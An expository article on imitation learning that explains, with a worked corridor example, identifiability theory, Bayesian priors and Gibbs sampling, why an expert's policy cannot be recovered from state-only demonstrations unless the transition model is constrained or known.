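# Imitation learning and the transition model: why an expert's policy cannot be recovered when the dynamics are left free

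## Policies, transition models and what it means to recover a policy

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns from recordings of another agent, the expert, and tries to reproduce how the expert chooses actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use robotic grasping to explain the method's appeal. A person can easily demonstrate grasping, but has trouble designing a numerical reward that would lead a machine to discover it. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopters and game-playing programs.

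Many recordings show what happened but not what the expert did to cause it. A car filmed from above may swerve because the driver turned the wheel or because the road was icy. An imitator that learns from such film has to work out how much of each change came from the expert's choices and how much from the behaviour of the world, and more than one answer may fit the film.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a transition model. The transition model T(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The full process also has a reward, but Šošić, Zoubir and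 Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, leave it out because asking what the expert does doesn't require one.

A small example has all these parts. An agent stands in a long corridor divided into numbered cells, and the state is the number of its cell. At each step it chooses left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent one cell the other way, so T(6|5,right) = 0.9 and T(4|5,right) = 0.1. Suppose that the expert, away from the ends of the corridor, chooses right with probability 0.75. A rightward step can then come about through a successful "right" or a failed "left", and its total probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. In general, the probability of moving from s to s' is

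P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over the actions.

A complete record of one step is a triple (s, a, s'). For example, (5, right, 4) records a failed attempt to go right. Without the action, it becomes the pair (5, 4), which could also be a successful move to the left. With the numbers above, a quarter of all leftward steps are failed attempts to go right. Recordings that list the expert's states but omit the actions are called state-only demonstrations. Video doesn't record the states directly either. The imitator must work out the state from each frame, which may show only part of it and also shows things that have nothing to do with the agent, such as a flickering lamp.

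Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues, 2022) uses "learning from demonstrations" for work with triples and "learning from observations" for work with pairs, but *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) uses "learning from demonstrations" for methods that use only states.

### Copying a policy when the actions are on record

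If the recordings include action labels, which give the action the expert took at each step, the imitator can estimate the policy by counting. If the expert passed through cell 5 two hundred times and chose right on 150 of them, the estimate of π(right|5) is 150/200, or 0.75. When there are too many states to count, as with camera images, engineers train a neural network to predict the action from the state, which is ordinary supervised learning with the action as the label. Both procedures are called behavioural cloning, and both minimise the log loss, the sum of log 1/π(a|s) over all recorded steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that with finitely many states, the policy that minimises this loss equals the observed action frequencies at every state the expert visited.

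No transition model enters this calculation, and the reason is visible in the probability of a whole recording:

P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) T(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

The likelihood is this probability as a function of the candidate policy and transition model, with the data held fixed. Its logarithm is a sum of log π terms plus a sum of log T terms. The second sum does not depend on the policy, so it does not affect which policy maximizes the likelihood. For cell 5, the log π terms add up to 150 log p + 50 log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.75. An imitator would get this estimate whether it assumed that moves succeed 50% or 99% of the time.

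Foster and colleagues use this reading of cloning as maximum likelihood to bound its error. The imitator uses n recorded trajectories to choose among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's trajectories and the expert's (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here ranging from 0 to 2) is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n. For a thousand candidates, a thousand trajectories and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.023. The bound has no term for the dynamics, and the expert need not be good at the task.

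Cloning gives no guidance in states the expert never visited, so an imitator that makes one mistake may enter such states and not recover. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the task's length, and that when the expert is deterministic, an imitator that knows the transition model can reduce that loss by a factor of at least the square root of the length. So a transition model can improve the imitator's performance, although estimating π(a|s) in the visited states does not require one. Cloning also copies whatever produced the recording, including mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies noisy experts, for whom a corrupted early step also puts everything that followed from it into the training data.

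Language models are the largest application of the idea. Foster and colleagues note that the same log loss underlies text generation, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, in the same way. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each new state is the old one with the chosen token appended, so anyone who has the text also has the actions. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, contrasts this with gameplay videos, robot videos and screen recordings, which are abundant on the internet but typically lack action labels.

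### Why the actions are often missing

One reason is that action labels take a lot of work to collect. Robot laboratories obtain them mostly by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer logs the commands. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at most about 20,000 hours of such data are publicly available. DROID, one of the better-known collections, has 350 hours, which took 50 people twelve months to gather. By contrast, HumanNet, a collection of web videos of human activity, has a million hours. Yet behavioural cloning for robots depends on action labels, and recent systems such as Gemini Robotics and GR00T N1 require them, according to *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*.

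Human video, the more plentiful kind of data, can help train robots. *SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) held the number of teleoperated demonstrations fixed and added videos of people performing the same tasks, which raised the robot's average success rate from 53.75% to 72.5%. Ma and colleagues found that a model first trained on 5,000 hours of human video had 24% lower error in predicting a real robot's actions than one first trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. Raw video doesn't record actions, so they first estimated the position of each hand and converted it into a stand-in action label.

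In other cases the observer has no access to the controls, whatever the budget. Boborzi and colleagues give the example of overhead traffic footage, which contains no direct information about throttle or steering angle. Šošić and colleagues say that an expert's controls can be monitored directly only under laboratory-like conditions. Another reason to do without actions is that copying them presupposes that expert and imitator have the same actions with the same effects, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Observation*. A slow robot cannot repeat the motor commands of a fast one, though it may be able to visit many of the same states.

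### Identifiability

When a recording contains only pairs of successive states, its likelihood is a product of terms P(s'|s), each of which depends on both the policy and the transition model. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) traces the same difficulty in economics to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upward because it was actually a supply curve, produced by shifts in demand. Supply and demand together determined the prices and quantities, so the data alone did not separate the two.

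Lewbel defines identification in terms of what one could learn from unlimited data of the kind available. A quantity is identifiable if that knowledge and the model's assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give the observed data exactly the same distribution, in which case no amount of such data can distinguish them. Because the definition includes the model's assumptions, a quantity may be identifiable only under a particular restriction.

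An explanation of the corridor is a policy paired with a transition model, and the imitator may care about only one of the two. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, define a function of the unknowns as identifiable if all observationally equivalent explanations give it the same value. The triples in a labelled recording of an expert who always goes right fix the policy and how rightward moves turn out, but they contain no attempt to go left, so any assumption about leftward moves fits them equally well. The policy is therefore identifiable, but the pair is not. With state-only demonstrations, even the policy may not be identifiable, because an unrestricted transition model can reproduce the 0.7 under any policy, which is why Šošić and colleagues assume that the transition model is known.

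This problem is different from having too little data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, stress that the study of identifiability assumes exact knowledge of the distribution of the observations, which removes sampling error. In the corridor with action labels, 200 visits to a cell give an estimate of π(right|s) with a standard error of about 0.03, and 20,000 visits reduce it to 0.003. Without the labels, if two policies both imply a rightward share of 0.7, more visits make the estimate of that share more precise but don't help distinguish the policies.

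An imitator can also learn very little about a policy that is identifiable. Suppose the imitator sees pairs and knows the transition model, but the corridor is so slippery that a move succeeds with probability 0.51. The share of rightward steps is now 0.49 + 0.02 π(right|s). Each policy gives a different share, so the policy is identifiable, but ten thousand steps from one cell leave an error of roughly 0.005 in the share, which becomes an error of 0.25 in the policy. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of models of choice under uncertainty, warns about the same gap between what is identifiable and what a realistic sample can estimate precisely. If the success probability is exactly 0.5, the two actions have identical effects and the policy is no longer identifiable.

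Some ambiguity is harmless. An imitator without action labels has to invent names, such as action 1 and action 2, and nothing in the pairs shows which one is "left". Swapping the two names in both the policy and the transition model leaves every P(s'|s) unchanged. Statisticians call this label swapping. Allman and colleagues count r! equivalent versions of any model with r hidden classes, and consider recovery up to such a renaming largely sufficient for practical use. Schur adopts the same standard for hidden actions and notes that a small amount of labelled data is then enough to attach the right names.

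Renaming the actions is harmless only if the renaming is the same in every state. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives an example in which code 1 stands for left in one state and for right in another. In a corridor of twenty cells, a uniform naming leaves two possibilities, and a few labelled steps are enough to tell which is correct. If the names can change from cell to cell, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, more than a million, and the imitator needs labels in every cell. Until it has them, the rule "always take action 1" could describe an expert who always moves right or one who paces back and forth.

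### What the expert does and what the expert wants

A policy describes what the expert does, while a reward function represents what the expert wants by assigning a number to each state or action. The expert is assumed to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Inferring the reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Šošić and colleagues take on a more modest task, which they call policy recognition, and they allow the expert to behave randomly or badly. One use they have in mind is fault detection, where the "expert" may be a malfunctioning machine whose behaviour no simple reward would explain.

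Two experts in the corridor may have identical policies but different rewards. One heads right to reach something it wants at the right-hand end, and the other to avoid something at the left. If a side door opens halfway along, the second expert may well leave through it while the first walks past. An observer who knew their rewards could predict this, and Šošić and colleagues report that models of an agent's intentions are reputed to carry over better to new situations. But inferring a reward is harder than inferring a policy, and usually requires prior knowledge of the task. Burnwal and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because many reward functions can explain one optimal policy; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, is compatible with any behaviour.

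Inferring a reward also depends on the transition model, even when every action is recorded. Choosing "right" is evidence that the expert wanted to go right only if the expert expected the action to lead there. An expert who believed the controls were reversed would choose "right" to go left.

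## How an unconstrained transition model explains every observed state change

If the expert's choice depends only on the current state, the probability of a state-only recording s₁, s₂, s₃, … is

P(s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) × P(s₃|s₂) × …

Even unlimited recordings therefore reveal at most how often the expert starts in each state and, for every state it visits, the probabilities P(s'|s) of what comes next. The policy affects these numbers only through the sum introduced earlier,

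P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

A weighted average of distributions is called a mixture. Here the components are the effects of the actions, and the weights are the policy. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, use the same equation for US governors, whose effort neither voters nor researchers observe. Their state is the logarithm of public spending per head, and the weight is the probability that the governor works hard rather than shirks. They point out that researchers cannot read either the weights or the transition probabilities directly from the data when the choices are hidden.

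To see how little the sum reveals about the policy, take any policy at all and call it π̃. It need not resemble the expert's. Pair it with a transition model in which every action has the same effect, namely T̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s) for every a. Because the probabilities π̃(a|s) add up to 1,

Σₐ π̃(a|s) T̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s) Σₐ π̃(a|s) = P(s'|s).

T̃ is a valid transition model, since its entries are probabilities that add up to 1 in each state. If nothing restricts the transition model, π̃ and T̃ together give the recordings exactly the distribution they have. Since π̃ was arbitrary, every policy is observationally equivalent to the expert's, so nothing about the policy is identifiable, not even which action the expert prefers.

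Šošić and colleagues warned in 2016 that, without some reasonable constraint, any observed transition "could be trivially explained by a corresponding local adaptation" of the transition model. The adaptation can be local because an unconstrained model can have different values in every state, so its values for cell 5 of the corridor don't restrict its values for cell 6. A transition model has absorbed a regularity when it accounts in this way for one that the expert's choices produced.

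The proof assumes that the expert has no memory. If the expert tends to keep moving in the same direction, its next step depends on the previous one, and a model T(s'|s,a) alone cannot reproduce this. The usual remedy is to include the previous cell in the state, and the proof then applies again.

### Four explanations of one corridor

Suppose the agent in the corridor steps left from cell 5 on 70% of its recorded visits and right on the other 30%. Each row of the table gives a policy and a transition model that together would produce these percentages.

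| Explanation | Expert chooses left | "Left" moves it left | "Right" moves it left | Share of leftward steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Single-minded expert | 1.0 | 0.7 | any value | 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Coin-tossing expert | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Perfect moves | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.0 = 0.7 |

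The coin-tossing expert prefers neither direction, but the floor slopes to the left, so half of its attempts to go right fail. The single-minded expert always tries to go left and slips 30% of the time. All four rows fit the recordings equally well.

Cell 5 has three unknowns (one for the policy and two for the transition model) and only one observed number. A corridor of twenty cells has eighteen interior cells, which makes 18 observed numbers and 54 unknowns. In general, with k actions and n possible next states, the recordings give n − 1 independent numbers per state, while there are k(n − 1) unknowns for the transitions and k − 1 for the policy. On a grid with four moves and four neighbouring squares, that is 3 observed numbers and 15 unknowns per state. The construction with π̃ and T̃ is still needed to show that the policy is free, because a system with too few equations can fix some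 of its unknowns.

The expert's policy can remain unrecoverable even when the transition model requires actions to make a difference. Suppose that the expert chooses "left" with probability p, and that the probability of a leftward step is 0.7 + (1 − p)ε after "left" and 0.7 − pε after "right". The average is 0.7 for any p and ε, although choosing "left" instead of "right" raises the chance of a leftward step by ε. With an effect of 0.3, every policy from "never left" to "always left" still fits. A larger effect narrows the range. If the two actions have to differ by at least 0.8, p must lie between 0.625 and 0.875, and if they have to differ by 1, only perfect moves and p = 0.7 remain. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call such a range the identified set, and a quantity that the data and assumptions confine to such a set is partially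 identified. However, the recordings do not contain the minimum effect, which is a property of the floor.

The same difficulty arises with every mixture whose components can take any form. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (2018) explains that the set of possible outcomes can be cut into pieces and each piece treated as a component. Cutting the outcomes of cell 5 into "left" and "right" gives the explanation with perfect moves. The paper also shows a distribution built from three bell curves that can be split into two less regular components in three equally valid ways.

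### The television and the remote control

Schur illustrates the problem with a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be broken, or someone out of frame may be using a remote control, and either would produce the same video. Proposition 4.1 of the paper states formally that recordings of a single demonstrator that show only which state followed which will, in general, fit several combinations of policy and transition model that are not just renamings of each other.

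Schur's proof needs only two possible next observations, each with probability 1/2. In one explanation, action 1 always leads to the first observation and action 2 always leads to the second. In another, each action leads to "its" observation only three times in four. Both have the demonstrator choosing each action half the time, so the example establishes that the transition model is not identifiable without settling the matter for the policy. It is easy to extend. Let the demonstrator choose action 1 with probability 3/4, let action 1 lead to the first observation with probability 2/3, and let action 2 never lead there. Since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, this fits too, with a different policy. (Schur goes on to show that recordings of sufficiently different demonstrators can resolve the ambiguity.)

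In video, information about the action can be lost at two steps. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the action combines with uncontrolled influences to change the physical state, which then changes the image. Different combinations of action and outside influence may produce the same physical change, and different physical changes may look the same on screen. If a cup slides to the left of the frame, someone may have pushed it or the camera may have turned. A change in the observation that the expert's action did not cause is called exogenous. Nam and colleagues conclude that, without further supervision or assumptions, there is no principled basis for deciding which part of a change represents the action. They add that controlled recordings often hide the problem because the agent dominates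 the scene.

### What depends on the choice of explanation

Any of the four explanations can be used to predict the expert's path or to generate more film of the same kind, because they all give the same forecasts. If the neighbouring cells behave like cell 5, each gives a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343, that the next three steps all go left. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017) takes this view of its mixture model, which fills gaps in tables. Filling the gaps requires only the overall distribution, which is unique even though its split into components is not.

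The explanations imply different outcomes if an agent acts differently. An agent that always chose left would step left every time if moves are perfect, 90% of the time on the slippery floor or the coin-tosser's sloping floor, and 70% of the time if the expert was single-minded. To travel twenty cells to the left, it would need an average of 20, 25 or 50 steps respectively. An engineer could not tell whether it was possible to improve on the expert, because if the expert was single-minded, it was already going left as fast as the floor allows.

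These explanations also predict different shares of leftward steps if the floor changes. Suppose somebody repairs the corridor so that every move succeeds, and the expert keeps its policy. The share would stay at 70% if moves had always been perfect, rise to 75% if the floor had been slippery, rise to 100% for the single-minded expert, and fall to 50% for the coin-tosser.

The difference matters to an imitator even in the original corridor, because an imitator has to choose actions. Suppose the slippery-floor explanation is true, and two imitators fit the recordings perfectly using the other explanations. The one that takes the expert to be single-minded will always choose left, so it will step left 90% of the time instead of 70%. The one that takes the expert for a coin-tosser will step left only half the time.

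### More recordings

*A general theory of identification* (2020) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with coining the word "identifiability" in 1949. The corridor example shows why more data do not provide identifiability. Suppose the agent leaves cell 5 ten thousand times, 7,000 of them to the left. An explanation that implies a leftward share of 0.6 has a log-likelihood 216 units below the best possible, which effectively rules it out. But every explanation in the table has the same log-likelihood, about −6,109, and they would still be tied after ten million steps. Recordings from other cells don't break the tie either, because each new cell adds three unknowns of its own.

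Several outcomes from the same hidden choice would help. According to *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data*, a mixture of k unrestricted distributions over categories is identifiable only when each hidden component produces at least about 2k − 1 draws, or about three for two actions. If the expert chose once and that choice produced three independent attempts to move from cell 5, all three would go left with probability 0.70 under perfect moves, 0.55 on the slippery floor, 0.43 for the coin-tosser and 0.34 for the single-minded expert. An observer could then tell the explanations apart. Ordinary recordings contain only one outcome per choice, because the agent chooses again each time it returns to cell 5.

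### Deterministic dynamics

If the floor never slips, each action always has the same result in a given state. If different actions also have different results, we can tell from each observed step which action the expert took, except for its name. The expert's policy in cell 5 must then be 70% one action and 30% the other.

The action names can still change from state to state, as in the example from Lachapelle in the previous section. If "action 1" means left in odd-numbered cells and right in even-numbered ones, an expert who goes left 70% of the time everywhere appears to choose action 1 with probability 0.7 in odd-numbered cells and 0.3 in even-numbered ones. This transition model is deterministic, like the original, so requiring determinism does not exclude it.

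Lachapelle describes a further failure when the expert's policy is deterministic too. If the expert goes left from every cell, a model that ignores the action and always predicts "the agent moves left" makes no errors. The policy then has no effect on the predictions, so any policy fits equally well. Requiring the actions to have different effects excludes this model, but that is a further assumption beyond determinism.

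Assuming determinism where it is false also leads to errors, because it attributes all the randomness to the expert's choices. An observer who relied on it would explain a broken television's behavior as a viewer pressing buttons at random. In the corridor, it leads to the explanation with perfect moves. The resulting estimate of 0.7 is close to the truth if the expert chose left 75% of the time, but badly wrong if the expert always chose left and sometimes slipped. The observer can't detect the error from the recordings, because perfect moves can always account for them.

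### A prior on the transition model

Bayesian statisticians can get an answer without imposing a hard constraint. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns, and use the data to update it to a posterior. Florens and Simoni cite a 1971 remark by Dennis Lindley that a lack of identifiability is no real difficulty for this approach, because a proper prior always leads to a well-defined posterior. But they also show that, given the identifiable part of the model, here the 0.7, the data never change the prior for the rest.

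Two recorded steps from cell 5 are enough to show how this works. Averaging the likelihood over the prior on the transition model gives the integrated likelihood, which depends only on the policy. Suppose that the prior is exchangeable, meaning that it treats all the actions alike. Then the integrated likelihood of the two steps is

C₁ Σₐ π(a|5)² + C₂ (1 − Σₐ π(a|5)²).

The sum Σₐ π(a|5)² is the probability that the expert makes the same choice on both visits. C₁ is the average probability of the observed steps if the two choices match, and C₂ is the average if they differ. Both constants come from the prior.

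If the leftward probabilities of the two actions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then C₁ is 1/3 and C₂ is 1/4 for two leftward steps. The integrated likelihood is then 0.33 for an expert who always makes the same choice and 0.29 for one who tosses a coin. For a step left followed by a step right, the values are 0.17 and 0.21. The recordings therefore appear to carry information about the policy, but the formula gives the same result for an expert who chooses left 75% of the time and one who does so 25% of the time, because the squares of the two choice probabilities sum to 0.625 in both cases. After a single recorded step, the integrated likelihood is the same for every policy.

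Unlimited data hardly help. If all policies are equally probable at the start and the share of leftward moves is exactly 0.7, the posterior is highest at p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, but only 1.43 times as high there as at "always left". The posterior mean is 0.5 whatever the expert did. This agrees with a theorem by Florens and Simoni that the posterior mean of any quantity converges to its prior mean given the identifiable part of the model.

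A more informative prior gives a more precise answer. From the same recordings, an analyst who is certain that moves succeed 90% of the time concludes that the expert chooses left with probability 0.75, while one who is certain of 80% concludes 0.83. If the analysts agree only that the probability of moving left differs by at least 0.8 between the two actions, the policy lies between 0.625 and 0.875, and their posteriors can still differ within that range. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) notes that the shape of the posterior inside an identified set depends on the prior even with unlimited data. Using a prior is still legitimate, and an analyst who has measured the floor has good reason to use the measurement, but then it is the measurement that separates the policy from the dynamics.

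The prior's contribution can be harder to notice in a long corridor. Suppose the expert follows one policy everywhere and the floor in each cell is drawn independently from the uniform prior above. The leftward share then varies from cell to cell with variance Σₐ π(a)²/12, so a long enough corridor would reveal the sum of squares. Florens and Simoni show that priors can identify otherwise unidentifiable quantities in certain models with this kind of variation. But the 12 comes from the uniform prior. If the real floor varies less than it would under that prior, the expert will seem more evenly divided between left and right than it is.

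### A preference for simplicity

We could also choose the simplest explanation that fits. For the television, the simplest explanation is that it is broken. In the corridor, it may well be the one with no expert, because "the thing in cell 5 moves left with probability 0.7" needs one number, and every explanation that includes a choice between two actions needs more.

Describing a system as an agent is sometimes simpler than describing it as a device. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two descriptions, where a device is described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained, while Newtonian physics predicts that path directly. But for a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's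 weights. The paper uses this comparison to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. The calculation requires the system's observed actions and a model of the environment to work out how an agent with each goal would behave, and state-only recordings include neither the actions nor the model.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine simplicity in a related problem. They assume that the observer knows the policy and the dynamics, and wants to split the policy into a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour. Any reward fits any policy, because the planner may ignore the reward, just as a transition model may ignore the action. They measure the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that degenerate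 pairs, such as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores it, are among the simplest that fit. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one.

The same reasoning applies to policies and transition models. Any explanation yields the probabilities P(s'|s) through a short sum over actions, so a program for P(s'|s) need not be much longer than a program for the explanation. Adding the instruction "every action has this effect" and a simple policy such as "always choose action 1" lengthens it only slightly. So even if the real floor and the real expert both follow simple rules, an explanation in which every action has the same effect is never much longer than the true one, and we cannot rely on a preference for short descriptions to reject it.

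## Fixing the transition model, and what happens when it is wrong

If the imitator knows the transition model, the sum over actions becomes an ordinary equation for the policy. In cell 5 of the corridor the agent steps left on 70% of its visits. If moves succeed 90% of the time and p is the probability that the expert chooses left, then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7,

so p = 0.75. The other three explanations of those recordings need a different floor, so knowledge of the floor rules them out.

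Epidemiologists solve the same equation when they use an imperfect diagnostic test to estimate the share of people who are infected. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this share as (positive share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity is the probability that an infected person tests positive and specificity is the probability that a healthy person tests negative. In the corridor, "infected" corresponds to choosing left and "positive" to moving left. If 0.7 of the moves go left and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the formula gives (0.7 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.75. The formula fails if the denominator is zero, because the test is then as likely to be positive for healthy people as for infected ones. This corresponds to the corridor floor on which both choices have the same effect.

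### When the solution is unique

With more actions and more possible next states, there is one equation for each next state. Let P_s be the vector of observed probabilities of moving from state s to each possible next state, and let π_s be the policy in s, with one entry per action. T_s is a matrix with one column per action, which lists the probabilities of the next states after that action. Then

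P_s = T_s π_s.

In cell 5 the columns of T_s are (0.9, 0.1) for "left" and (0.1, 0.9) for "right". Every policy is recoverable from P_s exactly when the columns are linearly independent, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. If they are dependent, there is a non-zero vector d with T_s d = 0. Adding a small multiple of d to a policy that uses every action changes the policy but not P_s. The result is still a policy, because the entries of d add up to zero whenever each column of T_s adds up to 1.

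The condition comes from the theory of mixtures. *Estimation of quantum finite mixtures* (2009) credits it to Henry Teicher for the case where the components are known. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) builds on a 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins for components that are unknown but belong to a known family. Such mixtures are identifiable, up to renaming the components, if and only if the members of the family are linearly independent. The family of all distributions over "left" and "right" fails this test, since (0.7, 0.3) is a weighted sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is another way to see why the data do not determine the policy when the transition model is unrestricted.

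The columns cannot be independent if there are more actions than possible next states. Suppose the expert in the corridor has a third action, "jump", which lands it in either neighbouring cell with equal probability. An expert who always jumps produces the same recordings as one who chooses left and right equally often. Some policies can still be recovered. If 90% of the steps go left, the expert must always choose left, because using either of the other actions would lower that share. *Estimation of quantum finite mixtures* allows for such exceptions on the boundary of the set of possible mixtures, here a leftward share of exactly 10% or 90%.

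Two actions with the same effect have identical columns, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Schur points out that their combined probability may still be identifiable. If walking left and shuffling left both succeed 90% of the time, the imitator can learn that the expert chooses one or the other with probability 0.75, but not how often it shuffles. That is enough to reproduce the expert's path on this floor, but not on an icy floor where only shuffling works.

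At the other extreme, each action in a state leads to exactly one next state, and no two actions lead to the same one. Each observed step then reveals which action the expert took, and *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) proves that in this case learning from states alone is equivalent to learning with action labels. The imitator also has a model of what each action does in each cell, so it can handle action names that change from cell to cell.

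An imitator can adjust its policy step by step until the state sequences it produces in the environment resemble the expert's, without solving the equations directly. Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such an algorithm in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*. It compares transitions rather than how often the agent visits each state, because very different policies can have the same visit frequencies. In a ring-shaped corridor, for example, an expert who always walks clockwise visits every cell as often as one who always walks anticlockwise. Even a perfect match of the transitions determines the policy only if the actions' effects are distinct enough.

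### Drawing the hidden actions

The equation for cell 5 assumes that the 70% is exact. A limited recording gives only an estimate, so the imitator also needs a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and it may benefit from combining evidence from many states. Šošić and colleagues do this by treating the expert's actions as unknowns and inferring them along with the policy.

The imitator needs the expert's actions to estimate the policy, but inferring those actions already requires the policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action a produced an observed step from s to s' is proportional to T(s'|s,a) π(a|s). *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) uses this formula to argue that a model which infers actions from pairs of states is ill-defined until someone specifies the policy. On the slippery floor, a leftward step came from the choice "left" with probability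 0.96 if the expert chooses left 75% of the time, but 0.9 if the expert chooses left 50% of the time.

Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, deals with this by alternating between the two. In the simplest version of the algorithm, every state has its own policy, and the computer repeats these steps:

1. For each recorded step from s to s', draw an action at random, giving each action a weight of T(s'|s,a) π(a|s) under the current policy.
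2. In each state, count how often each action came up in the draws.
3. Draw a new policy for each state from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameters are the counts plus a constant α.

The constant α works like a count of imaginary earlier choices of each action. With α = 1, all policies are equally probable before any data are observed. After enough rounds, the sampled policies follow the posterior, so their average estimates the policy and their spread measures the uncertainty.

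Suppose the agent leaves cell 5 one hundred times, 70 of them to the left, and the computer starts with a policy of 0.5. It then assigns the action "left" to about 63 of the 70 leftward steps and 3 of the 30 rightward ones. With 66 in total, the next policy is likely to be near 0.66, and the one after that about 0.71. Eventually the draws scatter around 0.745, slightly below 0.75 because of the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.06. With action labels, the standard deviation would be about 0.04. Even with a perfect transition model, an imitator without labels needs 1.75 times as many visits to this cell for the same precision.

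Šošić and colleagues also give a "collapsed" version, which averages over all possible policies instead of drawing one. It draws each action with a weight equal to T(s'|s,a) multiplied by the sum of α and the number of other steps from the same state that currently have that action. This version draws fewer quantities and usually settles faster, but it must process the steps from one state in sequence, whereas the ordinary version can draw all the actions in parallel.

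### How nearby states share a policy

A separate policy for each state is of little use when there are many states. The imitator learns nothing about states the expert never visited, and on a continuous plane the expert almost never returns to exactly the same point. Šošić and colleagues therefore group the states into clusters and assume that the expert uses one policy in each cluster. An additional step in the sampler moves a state to another cluster if that cluster's policy better explains the state's current actions.

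The prior on the clusters may favour groups of neighbouring states. One option is the Potts model from physics, in which a clustering is more probable the more often nearby states share a cluster. It needs a fixed maximum number of clusters. The other is the distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, in which each state links to itself or to another state, with nearer states more likely to be chosen. States connected by a chain of links form a cluster, so the data can determine how many clusters there are.

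The argument for such priors is that in most physical systems the dynamics change gradually from place to place, so the best action usually does too. Such a prior is an assumption about the expert, on top of the assumption that the transition model is known. It can supply information that a single state lacks. If walking and shuffling have the same effect in cell 5 but different effects in cell 6, and the expert uses one policy in both cells, the imitator can stack the two sets of equations and solve them together. But if the expert behaves differently in the two cells, the shared policy will be wrong in at least one of them.

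### Experiments with the correct model

In the first experiment of Šošić and colleagues, a simulated agent circles the origin of a plane. Each of its 24 actions moves it one unit in one of 24 equally spaced directions, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis. The agent can tell only which of sixteen regions it is in, and it uses eight local policies. In each region it chooses at random among the best direction and the two next to it. When it is more than five units from the origin, it reverses its direction of travel.

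The algorithm received ten trajectories of 100 steps each, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. At this noise level, one step often leaves several actions plausible, because neighbouring directions lead to points only 0.26 units apart. The researchers scored the results by the earth mover's distance between the inferred and true policies, which measures how much probability has to move, and through what angle, to turn one into the other.

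A mixture model that ignored the positions of the states did only slightly better than an untrained one, although the researchers gave it the correct number of local policies. The models that favoured clusters of neighbouring states recovered the expert's behaviour reasonably well. The distance-dependent process did best, even though it had to estimate the number of local policies, and its estimate peaked at the correct number. Its errors were largest at the boundaries between regions. Every model in the comparison had the transition model, so knowing it, though necessary here, was not sufficient with this amount of data.

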